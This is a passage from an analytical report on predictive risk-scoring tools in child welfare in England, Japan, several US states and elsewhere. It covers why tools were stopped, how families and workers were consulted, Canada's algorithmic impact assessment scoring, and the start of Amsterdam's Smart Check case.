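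#### Would the Pittsburgh tool have passed?

The Allegheny tool would very probably not have reached an average precision of 0.65. Even in its second version, only about 55 percent of the top-scoring referrals ended in removal, and the proportion falls steadily at lower scores. Yet the same model ranked about 76 percent of pairs correctly, a measure known as the area under the curve. Ten of the 24 English models also scored above 0.65 on that measure. Clayton and colleagues did not count this in their favour, calling it an "easy win" because a model can score well largely by recognising the many children who are not at risk.

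The English researchers rejected models on a standard that a tool in daily use in Pittsburgh would also have failed. They had good reason to be strict, because few children had the outcomes and a missed child could be in danger. But they set a benchmark of 0.65 for predictions without measuring how well social workers predict the same outcomes, or whether social workers make better decisions with a score. The Colorado trial suggests that a mediocre prediction can still help a team that is free to disagree with it. The English result shows that these models were too weak to rely on, but not whether they would have been useful as one piece of information among several.

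Setting the threshold for success in advance was still the best feature of the study. Researchers who have spent 18 months building models are tempted to choose a measure that makes the models look good, and this team could have chosen the area under the curve. Sanders said the evidence had changed his view of the technology. He challenged anyone who claimed that such tools work to "transparently publish how effective their models are", and promised to release his team's code so that others could look for mistakes. He later said the models had shown no systematic bias beyond any already in the records.

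ADCS, which represents directors of children's services, replied that the study had not tried to establish whether machine learning could ever work, and that the technology might be worth exploring further. The Department for Education said it expected more councils to use it. Claudia Megele, who chaired a network of senior social workers, argued that council data lacked the depth and structure needed for prediction, and that software would be more useful for compiling case histories and passing documents between agencies. Megele knew the records, and her point about the data supports the ethics reviewers' doubts about readiness.

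No council had to change anything as a result. Hackney, in London, had dropped its tool, the Early Help Profiling System, in late 2019, before either the ethics review or the test results came out. The council had commissioned the tool from the company Xantura and said that it had not "realise[d] the expected benefits". It is the only English tool in live use known to have been stopped around this time. In The MJ, a magazine for local government, Sanders complained that councils disclosed too little about their tools for families to know what was happening to them. This lack of disclosure also makes it hard to tell whether any council decided against buying a tool because of the review or the tests.

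### Japan: six in ten, according to senior staff

Japan's government set out to build one tool for the whole country. Under Japanese child welfare law, a child guidance centre that suspects abuse can take a child from home into "temporary protection", as a rule for up to two months. In the 2022 financial year, the centres handled 214,843 reports of abuse and took 29,860 children into temporary protection because of abuse. Many centres were short of staff, and the tool was meant to help them decide.

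*A Look Back at Media Coverage of AI for Child Abuse Assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) describes how the tool was built and tested. Developers trained it on about 5,000 records of abuse. Staff had to answer 91 questions about a case, such as where the child had injuries and how the parents behaved. The tool then displayed scores from 0 to 100 for the need for protection and the risk of further abuse. By March 2024 the prototype was nearly complete. Ten local governments then ran it on 100 past cases, and senior staff at their centres gave their opinion of the protection score.

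| Opinion of senior staff | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Score too high | 13 |
| Score too low | 41 |
| Range of scores too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No objection | 38 |

The Children and Families Agency, which had taken over the project, brought in outside experts to study the results and then postponed the release. It thought that few centres would use the tool, and that the scores were not accurate enough and could lead staff to the wrong decision. By then the government had spent about one billion yen (roughly $7 million) over several years.

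Newspapers reported the result as an error rate. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, wrote that the tool was "incorrect in about 60 percent of cases". The figure is the share of cases in which senior staff doubted the score. The English researchers compared scores with what later happened to the children, but nobody did this in Japan. The staff may have been wrong in some of the 62 cases. They were reviewing old cases, so they may also have known how some of them ended.

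Even so, senior staff were a sensible benchmark for this tool. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, in *On the Use of AI in Child Abuse Cases* (2022), had hoped above all that it would improve the decisions of inexperienced workers. It would have done so if it had passed on the judgement of veterans, but it did not. The ministry had listed the gap between the AI's judgement and that of veterans as a known problem more than two years before the test. The disagreement was also worrying because two-thirds of the disputed scores were too low, some of them in serious cases, and a low score could reassure a new worker who ought to be alarmed.

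The poor results had fairly mundane causes. Staff could record whether a child had an injury but not how bad it was. The 91 questions left out important signs such as weight loss, but they were already a burden, so adding more was impractical. In a 2020 survey, over nine in ten responding centres were not analysing their own data. Leslie and colleagues would have recognised this as a lack of readiness, though Kishimoto and Kudo give no indication that anyone commissioned an ethics review of the Japanese tool.

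The agency did give an ethical reason for its decision, though its case was strong enough without it. It said that because a child's life may depend on the choice, there must be no risk of the tool working to a child's disadvantage. No tool could meet that standard if it were taken literally, and neither could the present system, in which staff use a paper checklist and sometimes misjudge cases.

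#### A death that did not stop a tool

Mie, a prefecture in central Japan, had been using a different tool since July 2020. A four-year-old girl there died in May 2023, and police arrested her mother. Reporters learned that the tool had given the girl's case a "protection rate" of 39 percent, and many stories implied that the centre had left her at home because of that figure.

In fact, staff decided in February 2022 not to take the girl into protection, because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to cooperate. They did not run the tool until the next day, and nobody updated the figure in the 15 months before she died. The 39 percent was also easy to misread. It was the share of similar past cases in which centres had taken children into protection, not a measure of how much danger the girl was in.

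A committee investigated for months and reported in March 2024 that staff had barely used the tool's analysis in their decision. It recommended making better use of the technology, and the prefecture told staff to check the tool's assessment consistently. Kishimoto and Kudo think the AI was a scapegoat that drew attention away from human responsibility. The case shows the risk of judging tools by their press coverage, since the prefecture had reasonable grounds to keep this one even though journalists had linked it to a child's death. The government shelved another tool that had harmed nobody.

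### Illinois and Oregon: ending a tool already in use

Illinois dropped its tool after staff had used it on real families. Ho and Burke mention the state as a notable case, and the Chicago Tribune reported the details in December 2017. The tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, came from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its partner, the software company Mindshare Technology. It gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent probability of death or injury, and 369 of them a 100 percent probability. It also failed to flag some children who then died in widely publicised cases. Beverly Walker, who ran the state's child welfare department, ended the arrangement and told the newspaper that the tool was not predicting the bad cases.

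A reviewer could have found the fault by comparing the predicted number of deaths and injuries with the state's own records. If the probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been hurt. The check requires no access to the vendor's code, and the department could have made it a condition of the contract.

Oregon's decision is harder to interpret. The state had used its Safety at Screening Tool at the child abuse hotline since 2018. Like the Allegheny tool that inspired it, the Oregon tool predicted whether a report would lead to a child's removal if the agency investigated. But it used only child welfare records, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019), and so left out the jail and health records that caused so much argument in Pittsburgh.

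The department had also worked on fairness more openly than most. In 2020 two of its researchers, Jordan Purdy and Brian Glass, described a second model, which predicted whether a child could safely return home from foster care. They wrote that without correction it was plainly unfair. To spread the model's errors more evenly, they set a different cutoff for each racial group, and they measured how much accuracy would be lost with each step towards equality. The department had paused the pilot of that model by April 2022.

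At the end of that month, Ho and Burke's article described the Carnegie Mellon findings on racial disparity in Pittsburgh and named Oregon as a state with a similar tool. Within weeks, according to a later Associated Press report, Oregon officials told staff that the hotline would stop using the state's tool at the end of June. They said they wanted to reduce disparities in which families the state investigates. The hotline would switch to Structured Decision Making, the checklist that the Allegheny developers had compared with their own model. A spokesman said the old tool would not fit the new process. Oregon senator Ron Wyden had meanwhile been asking the department about racial bias.

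The timing suggests that the article and the senator's questions at least hastened the decision. But a state does not usually redesign its hotline in three weeks, so the change was probably already under way. The evidence was also a poor fit for Oregon, because it concerned another agency's tool, with different data, and its most striking figures described what that tool would do without staff. Oregon needed to compare its own decisions before and after 2018. That might have shown that the tool was making disparities worse, or that the state was about to give up a tool that helped.

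### California: a refusal that did not bind Los Angeles

California's Department of Social Services explored statewide predictive models for years before abandoning the idea in 2019. A spokesman, Scott Murray, told Ho and Burke that the state had looked into how the tool might affect racial equity and that "these findings resulted in the state ceasing exploration".

In a better-known statement, quoted by NCCPR, the department said that "universal-level risk stratification" is "unethical" and that the department has "no intention to use it". The term means scoring every family, whether or not anyone has reported it. The department objected that singling out families who have had no contact with child welfare violates their privacy and their right to raise children as they see fit, and called this an "overreach" by government. This objection applies even if the model is perfectly accurate and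 the services are voluntary, so it contradicts the main premise of Hello Baby in Pittsburgh.

NCCPR uses the statement to embarrass Allegheny County, which is fair, but California's objection to universal scoring should be kept separate from its decision to drop its proposal altogether. The objection would still have allowed a tool that scores families only after someone has reported them. The only available explanation for the decision is Murray's brief remark about racial equity, which does not describe the findings or identify who produced them.

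Despite the state's decision, Los Angeles County was piloting a tool by 2022 that identifies the highest-risk cases among families already under investigation. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), who led the project, list two ethics reviewers, Brett Drake and Melissa Jonson-Reid, on the same page as the people responsible for supervision and monitoring. NCCPR, which complained that the Pittsburgh reviewers were too close to the developers, makes the same complaint about Putnam-Hornstein's tools in general.

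In the first months of the pilot in Lancaster, one of the three offices, Black children were the subject of nearly half of the investigations that the tool flagged, though they were 22 percent of the city's children. The tool may have contributed to this disparity, but it scored only families whom the county was already investigating. If Black children were also the subject of nearly half of those investigations, the tool added nothing to the existing disparity. The county gave no immediate explanation when Ho and Burke reported the figures.

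### What actually stops a tool

Most of these decisions had more than one cause. The table gives the one that the evidence best supports as decisive.

| Tool | Who stopped it | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2017 | Director of the state department | Practical failure | Publicity about children's deaths |
| California, 2019 | State department | Ethical objection, over racial equity | Possibly its wider concern about privacy |
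| Hackney, 2019 | The council | Practical failure | Unclear |
| English test models, 2020 | Nobody had to: they never went into use | Failed test | Doubts in the ethics review |
| Japan, 2024–25 | National agency | Failed test | The burden of 91 questions |
| Oregon, 2022 | State department | Probably press and political pressure | A new screening process, concern about disparities |

A commissioned ethics review was not the deciding cause in any of the six cases, and the minister who halted New Zealand's newborn study did not rely on one either. California comes closest, because officials there stopped for an ethical reason, but as far as anyone has shown, they reached it through their own inquiry. England's review was the most sceptical, but it was not assessing a particular tool that it could have stopped.

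Six cases are too few to support a precise conclusion, and the list probably understates what reviews achieve, because an agency that drops a plan after a critical draft has little reason to publish the draft. Still, there are reasons to expect the pattern. An agency that commissions a review of a particular tool has usually already decided that it wants the tool. Reviewers tend to respond with conditions, which the agency can accept in principle and work out later. It is harder for an agency to partly accept the result of a test with a pass mark. Journalists and senators can also put pressure on an agency to stop, which ethicists rarely can.

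Tests and ethics reviews can work together, though. The English threshold of 0.65 was partly an ethical choice about how many wrong flags and missed children are tolerable. Reviewers could set that number, and decide who has to act on it, before the developers have results to defend. Kishimoto and Kudo propose something similar for Japan. They argue that officials there rarely cancel a programme once it has begun, because doing so means admitting a mistake and can damage a career. They therefore want agencies to agree at the start on the criteria for going ahead or stopping, and on how to investigate a failure.

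### How long a stop lasts

Several of these refusals have proved partial or temporary. Japan's Children and Families Agency turned to transcribing and summarising interviews, much as Megele had recommended in England. It plans to try again with a model that uses case notes instead of ticked boxes. In January 2026 it invited bids to put AI tools into child guidance centres across the country (*Notice of Procurement*, 2026).

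In the United States, StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that 21 agencies sent representatives to a federal meeting promoting predictive models, and that Idaho was about to launch one. It lists California and Oregon among the states with counties that use a model, despite Oregon's 2022 decision. Erin Dalton, the department director in Allegheny County, told StateScoop that other states hold back mainly because they fear their data are poor. If she is right, the main obstacle for most of them is practical, and better databases would remove it without anyone having answered California's objection.

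## Consultation with families, workers and communities

California's objection to scoring every family came from state officials. Allegheny County presented its plans for both its tools to local groups before launching them. Since 2018, researchers have asked parents and child welfare workers elsewhere in the United States what they think of predictive risk models, and the answers have mostly been more critical than those the county reported.

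### Six meetings about the hotline tool

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports holding six meetings devoted to the hotline tool. It held three early in the project to collect comments from outside organisations and funders, then three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. It says the feedback "influenced the project throughout its development", but does not say how many people came, how many of them were parents it had investigated, or what anyone asked for.

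The open meetings covered the work so far, the timeline for introducing the tool and the results. By then the county had probably made the main decisions. Its 2014 tender already asked for predictive analytics, and in mid-2015 it chose the hotline as the place to use the tool. The early meetings may have influenced that choice, but the developers' account of the choice doesn't mention the meetings.

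Some of those who took part were satisfied. Scott Hollander, who runs KidsVoice, which advocates for children in the system, told the Associated Press (2017) that the county had "vetted" the tool with many advisory and community groups. Rachel Berger, who heads child advocacy at Pittsburgh's children's hospital, praised the county in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) for seeking the community's views. Both know the system well, but neither spoke as a parent whom the tool might flag.

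Erin Dalton told the same newspaper that people had raised concerns about racial and economic bias, and added, "We raised those concerns ourselves." If so, any precaution against bias can't be attributed to the meetings alone. The county said it left race out of the hotline tool because including it did not improve accuracy.

### Was all input incorporated into Hello Baby?

Allegheny County began consulting on Hello Baby in 2017, three years before the launch. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) lists nine kinds of participants, including families who had used prevention services, frontline staff, paediatricians, family court judges, funders and civil rights organisations. The county asked families and workers how comfortable they were with using data to find and contact parents. DHS writes that "all input was incorporated into the development process."

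The county's summary omits the individual comments and the number of people who made them, so outsiders cannot check the word "all". It lists five recurring themes. Participants wanted services that adapt as needs change, an alliance with families instead of a hierarchy, fewer separate providers, honesty about what services can do, and staff who can earn trust.

The programme fits these themes fairly well. A two-person team works with each Priority family, plans with the parents, and lets them leave and return until the child turns three. The county says the sessions also shaped how much it tells service providers about a family. Without a plan from before 2017, it is hard to tell how much of this the county would have done anyway.

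All five themes concern services and staff, although the county had asked about data. The list also leaves out at least one objection. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that when they met members of the community, it was "immediately apparent" that including race raised concerns about bias, so they excluded it. This is the clearest change to either model's data that the developers attribute to consultation. However, race added no predictive power, and elsewhere in the same report they give that as the reason for excluding it.

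Some communities also feared, as Daro did, that accepting help would lead to more reports to child protection. The county responded by training outreach workers and did not change the model.

Veale asked for public participation in the county's work on discrimination, and the county left that request to the Pittsburgh Task Force. It did more about communication. Allegheny County DHS describes a hospital handout, a list of answers to common questions, and explanations that it tested on users with help from the Camden Coalition, a non-profit. These mainly responded to the ethics reviewers. The claim that the county incorporated all input is therefore plausible for the services but unsupported for the model.

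### What call screeners noticed

The county's consultants interviewed 23 administrators and staff in July 2016, a month before the hotline tool's launch. It was late to change the design by then, and the interviews mostly dealt with preparing staff to use the tool. In a February 2017 survey, half of the call screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk. Nearly three-quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent often did.

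Some of these doubts may have been well founded, since the live tool miscalculated some scores during its first year. Screeners also complained more generally that the score could not reflect recent improvements in a family's circumstances. The county added a way for them to report scores that looked wrong. Its account doesn't say whether these reports helped to uncover the miscalculation, but the episode is a good reason to consult workers after launch as well as before.

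Later interviews were less reassuring about training. In the 2017 survey, 89 percent of screeners said they understood the tool's data sources. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) summarises research from 2022 that found screeners did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different entries to work out how it behaved, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the score and thought the county discounted their feedback.

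In response, the department planned a training module, a clearer display of risk, and guidance for screeners on when their overrides help or hurt. The guidance may be useful, but it gives screeners feedback from the county and doesn't address their complaint, which was about feedback from them to the county.

In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) found a similar burden on staff at another agency, which they observed for two years. Caseworkers there had to do extra work to repair the disruption that algorithms caused. One simple tool built around the caseworkers' own decisions led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it.

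### Asking about wording, fairness and whether to predict at all

The largest of these studies is *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), whose team included developers of the Allegheny tools. The team held workshops with 83 people, including families in the system, agency employees and service providers. They found that much of people's discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system. They suggested greater transparency and better communication. These would help people who misunderstand a tool, but not those who understand it and distrust the agency.

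*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides by one of the researchers (Chouldechova, 2020), reports that participants approved of offering young mothers home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child, which is about the removal rate in Hello Baby's Priority tier. They were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could take this as advice not to mention the tool, or as a sign that people do not want it used. Not mentioning it would conflict with the request for honesty from Hello Baby's own participants.

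Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, asked what would make such a tool fair. They interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each, using artificial cases based on Allegheny data. For five characteristics, including race, they asked whether a fair tool should follow each of three rules:

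- **Unawareness:** the tool ignores the characteristic.
- **Statistical parity:** the tool flags the same share of each group, so P(F = 1 | A = a) = P(F = 1 | A = b).
- **Equalised odds:** the tool has the same error rates in each group, so P(F = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Participants supported equalised odds in 67 percent of their answers, statistical parity in 43 percent and unawareness in 42 percent. Equalised odds means the tool flags the same share of each group among children truly at high risk, and the same share of each group among children who are not. Statistical parity means it flags the same share of each group overall, and unawareness means it does not use the child's group. Participants split six to six over whether the tool should ignore race. They seldom all agreed when comparing individual cases, and some found cases with many details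 hard to take in.

The most popular rule can still leave a racial gap in the share of children flagged. Suppose 10 percent of Black children and 5 percent of white children are at high risk, and in both groups the tool catches 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It then flags 15 percent of Black children (0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) and 12.5 percent of white children (0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 95). That gap may be acceptable if the difference in risk is real. The interviewers' diagrams showed which children were truly at risk, but no agency knows this, so real tools use removals instead. Anyone who thinks removals are biased therefore has reason to reject the result.

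For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use these models at all. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, most of whom were child welfare workers, parents whom agencies had investigated, or both. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

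Participants worried that the models would bring more families under surveillance and give an official justification to existing racism. Several proposed using the data to evaluate the child welfare system instead. One worker argued that if a family has six past cases, the agency has failed to help it six times, and that the cases show nothing about the parents. Others suggested a tool to tell teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family, or wanted cash for families and better working conditions instead of new technology. A few thought a model could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

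The people consulted disagreed about whether to use predictions to offer help, as Hello Baby does. Some wanted models used to direct housing or child care to families in need. Others expected such offers to bring more surveillance.

Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents, so the sample probably leans towards critics. Most were from New York and California, and only one was a former foster child. The county's 2024 summary says their concerns "did not appear justified" and points out that nobody had shown the participants evidence that such tools narrow racial gaps. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the models worsen disparities, but it does not answer the request for families to have more say, which an evaluation could not refute because it isn't a factual claim.

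Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents three times each for *Calculated Risks*, which reports that New York City has gone from two predictive models to five. The parents said they felt the effects of a score they could not see, both in the services required of them and in how caseworkers treated them. Several said that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. Interviews cannot separate the score's effects from those of the investigation, but they can reveal consequences that nobody thought to measure.

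### Which requests led to changes

The table compares the main requests and complaints with what Allegheny County did. The last three rows come from the 2022 workshops, which the county did not organise and had no duty to act on.

| Request or complaint | What the county did | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave race out of Hello Baby | Left it out, at no cost in accuracy | Data |
| Limit what service providers learn | Gave them a tier, not a score | Access to data |
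| Make help simpler and more flexible | Assigned one team to each Priority family | Services |
| Do not let help lead to more reports | Trained outreach workers | Training |
| Some hotline scores look wrong | Added a way for screeners to report them | Monitoring |
| Screeners do not understand the score | Planned more training and a clearer display | Communication |
| Give families power over the use of models | No documented change | None |
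| Use the data to evaluate agencies | Already had outside evaluations of the tool | None traceable to the request |
| Give the money to families instead | No documented change | None |

No documented request changed the purpose of either tool or the decision to go ahead. Refusing a request can still be reasonable. The hotline tool cost about $1.19 million to develop and evaluate, or roughly $75 for each referral the county received in 2017. A single payment of that size would do little for a family, so the request for cash is stronger as an argument about priorities than as a proposal for spending this budget.

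### Does consultation improve a tool or only lend it approval?

Supporters of consultation argue that it gives a tool legitimacy and catches mistakes developers would miss. Cheng and colleagues cite a Boston plan to set school start times by algorithm, partly to improve racial equity. The plan did not account for families with children at several schools. This omission was hardest on low-income parents with inflexible jobs, and the plan failed for lack of support. Talking to a few of these parents beforehand might have exposed the problem.

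Critics reply that once an agency has decided to build a tool, consultation mostly helps to win support for it. One participant suspected that Stapleton and colleagues had invented such models and were collecting objections to prepare answers. The suspicion was wrong, but it shows how consultation can look to people who have no power over the result. The ACLU argues that developers make policy through their design choices. One such choice is the rule that gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child, and the county's accounts of its meetings don't mention asking families about it.

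Supporters of consultation say it improves tools, while critics say it only lends them approval. Comparing plans from before and after a meeting, as one would for an ethics review, would help to settle the dispute. If the supporters are right, some of the changes should cost the agency money or make the tool less accurate, whereas the critics' view implies changes mostly to leaflets and training. Allegheny's record fits the critics' view better for the models and the supporters' view better for Hello Baby's services, though minutes of the meetings could change that judgement.

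Allegheny County can document how consultation influences a tool, as it did for its homelessness tool. Its Department of Human Services reports that people questioned the accuracy and completeness of its records. The department responded with quality checks and an alternative assessment based on people's own answers.

Showing that the tool is legitimate requires separate evidence from the families the county scores, not only from the groups it invites. Robin Frank, the Pittsburgh family lawyer, told Ho and Burke that many people did not know the hotline tool was in use. A survey of scored families would show whether they knew about the tool and accepted it. Hello Baby's opt-out figures would be a useful start.

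It would also help to know whether an agency would have dropped its tool if the people it consulted had objected. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, but they did so by organising against the plan, which is evidence of political power more than of successful consultation. Stopping criteria agreed at the start, like those proposed for Japan, could specify which objections would make an agency stop.

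The Māori reviewers in New Zealand recognised that consultation can come too early or too late. An agency could therefore consult twice, first on whether to build a tool, before it invites bids, and then on how to design it, once there is a draft. Giving investigated parents a veto would be harder to justify, because the children whom a tool might protect also have a stake, and few of them are ever consulted. Adults who grew up in foster care, and others whom no agency helped in time, could describe what is at stake for those children, but they were almost absent from the 2022 workshops.

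## Impact assessments required by law or policy

Allegheny County consulted people about its tools voluntarily and decided what to ask them. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system in decisions about people. The answers put the system in one of four risk levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

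The directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department cannot avoid the questionnaire by pointing out that staff make the final decision. Agencies often make that point when they defend child welfare scores.

### How Canada turns answers into duties

The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to manage it, worth up to 77. Questions about the data and about the effects on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points. They cover, for example, whether the system uses personal information and whether a decision can be reversed. Only four of the 41 questions about managing risk, worth 10 of the 77 points, are about consultation.

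If R is the total for risk and M the total for mitigation, the final score S is

S = R, if M is less than 80 percent of 77 (61.6 points)

S = 0.85 × R, if M is 80 percent or more

The level depends on S as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the main duties in the April 2023 version of the directive. The government began another review in 2024, so some details may have changed.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
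|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice that the system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
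| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Repeated courses, with checks on completion |
| Who must approve use | Nobody | Nobody | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. So only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department before use.

Because of the discount for mitigation, a department's own answers can affect who has that power. A system with 140 risk points scores 83 percent, which puts it at Level IV. If the department reports 62 points of safeguards, the score falls to 119, or 70 percent. The system drops to Level III, where one outside reviewer is enough and the department can approve its own project. With 61 points, it would have received no discount. It makes sense to reward departments for precautions, but it would be safer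 if the discount didn't also remove the outside approval.

The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question, a rule that is harder to defend. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has never looked into a possible harm can score lower than one that investigated and found it.

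Many systems face few requirements. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps organise work on Employment Insurance claims show 30 risk points, about 18 percent of the current maximum. That put the model at Level I, which requires no outside review or public notice. A child protection score would probably be rated much higher, because it draws on sensitive records and can contribute to a family's separation.

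At Level II and above, the department must publish the outside experts' review, or a plain summary, before the system goes into use. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. But the department chooses the reviewers, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The directive therefore does little about the problem critics saw in Pittsburgh, where the reviewers had worked with the developers.

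Canada's provinces run most child protection, so the federal directive would rarely apply to a hotline tool. A similar rule in Allegheny County would have required the county to publish a review or summary before the tool launched in August 2016, rather than eight months later. The county would also have had to update its assessment before widening the use of the scores, for instance by showing them to investigators' supervisors. But people would have noticed that using one score per household widened the racial gap only if the reviewers had asked for that comparison.

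### The European Union, the United States and New Zealand

Other governments have adopted assessment duties of their own, but none of the three below makes a department wait for an outsider's approval.

| | Who should carry out an assessment | Position in December 2026 | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Public bodies, and some private ones, that use AI systems the law classes as high-risk | Duty postponed to December 2027 | No approval needed, but regulators can act against a dangerous system |
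| United States | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | In force | The agency itself |
| New Zealand | Public agencies, under a charter and official guidance | Voluntary | No outside approval needed |

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. It must send the result to a national regulator but need not wait for a reply. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments agreed in May 2026 delayed it by sixteen months. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, calls the package a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

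It is also unclear whether the duty would apply to a child abuse hotline. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, but it does not name child protection screening. European data protection law separately requires an assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the organisation cannot reduce that risk enough, it must consult the data protection authority, which can prohibit the processing. However, this consultation depends on the organisation admitting that a high risk remains.

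An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. High-impact AI means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum does not bind the states and counties that run child protection, even when they use federal money.

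Many of New Zealand's public agencies signed the Algorithm Charter in 2020, and the government published a framework for AI in the public service in 2025. Both encourage agencies to assess risks, explain how they use algorithms and keep people involved in decisions, but neither lets an outsider veto a tool. An agency today therefore has roughly as much freedom as the Ministry of Social Development had when it wrote its 2014 privacy assessment. The Privacy Commissioner can order an agency to comply with privacy law, but usually does so only after a breach.

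### What is known about the effects

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often these assessments change a system. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they have to publish only the second version. If a department drops a sensitive data source between the two, the published form describes the safer system without recording the change, so it looks much like the form for a system that was never changed. Publishing both versions would take little work and would let outsiders see what difference the assessment made.

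Canadian officials have been fairly open about the regime's weaknesses. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the regime's scope, the peer review requirement and the timing of publication among the challenges. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed changes to the assessment's questions and scoring, reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress.

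People who write assessments elsewhere describe a less orderly process than the official forms suggest. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Most organisations improvised procedures to fit the way they already worked instead of closely following an established method. They seldom considered trade-offs, such as whether protecting privacy might make some other harm more likely. The professionals also thought the interests of the people whose data were at stake tended to be neglected.

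This last finding is the most troubling, because the assessment is meant to protect those people. It is also somewhat credible because insiders admitted it. But the researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' referrals, so the results cannot show how common the problem is. They also cite an earlier review that found contradictory results across studies of privacy assessments, including on whether the methods work.

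Several of the professionals expected organisations to build the EU's new rights assessments on their existing data protection assessments. That would save effort, and some liked having a single assessment cover everything, though others worried about fatigue. Staff might also carry over the narrower questions from the data protection assessments. They could then establish that a county may lawfully use a grandmother's treatment records without considering whether it is fair for those records to raise a child's score.

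Record-keeping can also change how people work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records that organisations keep so that others can check their algorithms. It found tension between organisations' own aims and outsiders' requirements, and evidence that some employees resisted the new practices. In child protection, staff who expect auditors to read their notes might explain an override more carefully, or they might stop overriding the score because agreeing with it requires less explanation. An agency can check for this by comparing override rates before and after it introduces the records.

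Deciding what to assess is also difficult. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an outside assessment of a recruitment tool at a large public organisation. The assessment traced how information moved through the whole hiring process, including the human decisions, because a model can pass a fairness test while the process around it remains unfair. Allegheny's household rule, which widened the racial gap after the model had scored each child, is a good example of this problem.

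None of this research identifies a system that an agency abandoned because of a required assessment. The best-documented case of officials assessing a tool at length and then giving it up comes from welfare administration in the Netherlands.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam were deciding which applications for welfare benefits to investigate for errors or fraud. The city hoped that using a model called Smart Check to make that choice would help it investigate fewer people, find more of the incorrect applications and treat applicants more equally. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in a joint investigation published in June 2025.

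Amsterdam had strong reasons to be careful with Smart Check. A few years earlier, in a national scandal, Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Amsterdam left out nationality, gender and age, and limited Smart Check to 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Before using the model on anyone, the city also assessed the risks, sought criticism from outside experts and tested for bias.

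#### A correction that worked on old cases

The test found that the model wrongly flagged migrants and people without Dutch citizenship more often than others, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The developers responded by changing how much weight different records of past investigations had in training.

A standard method of this kind gives each record from group g with outcome y the weight

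w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

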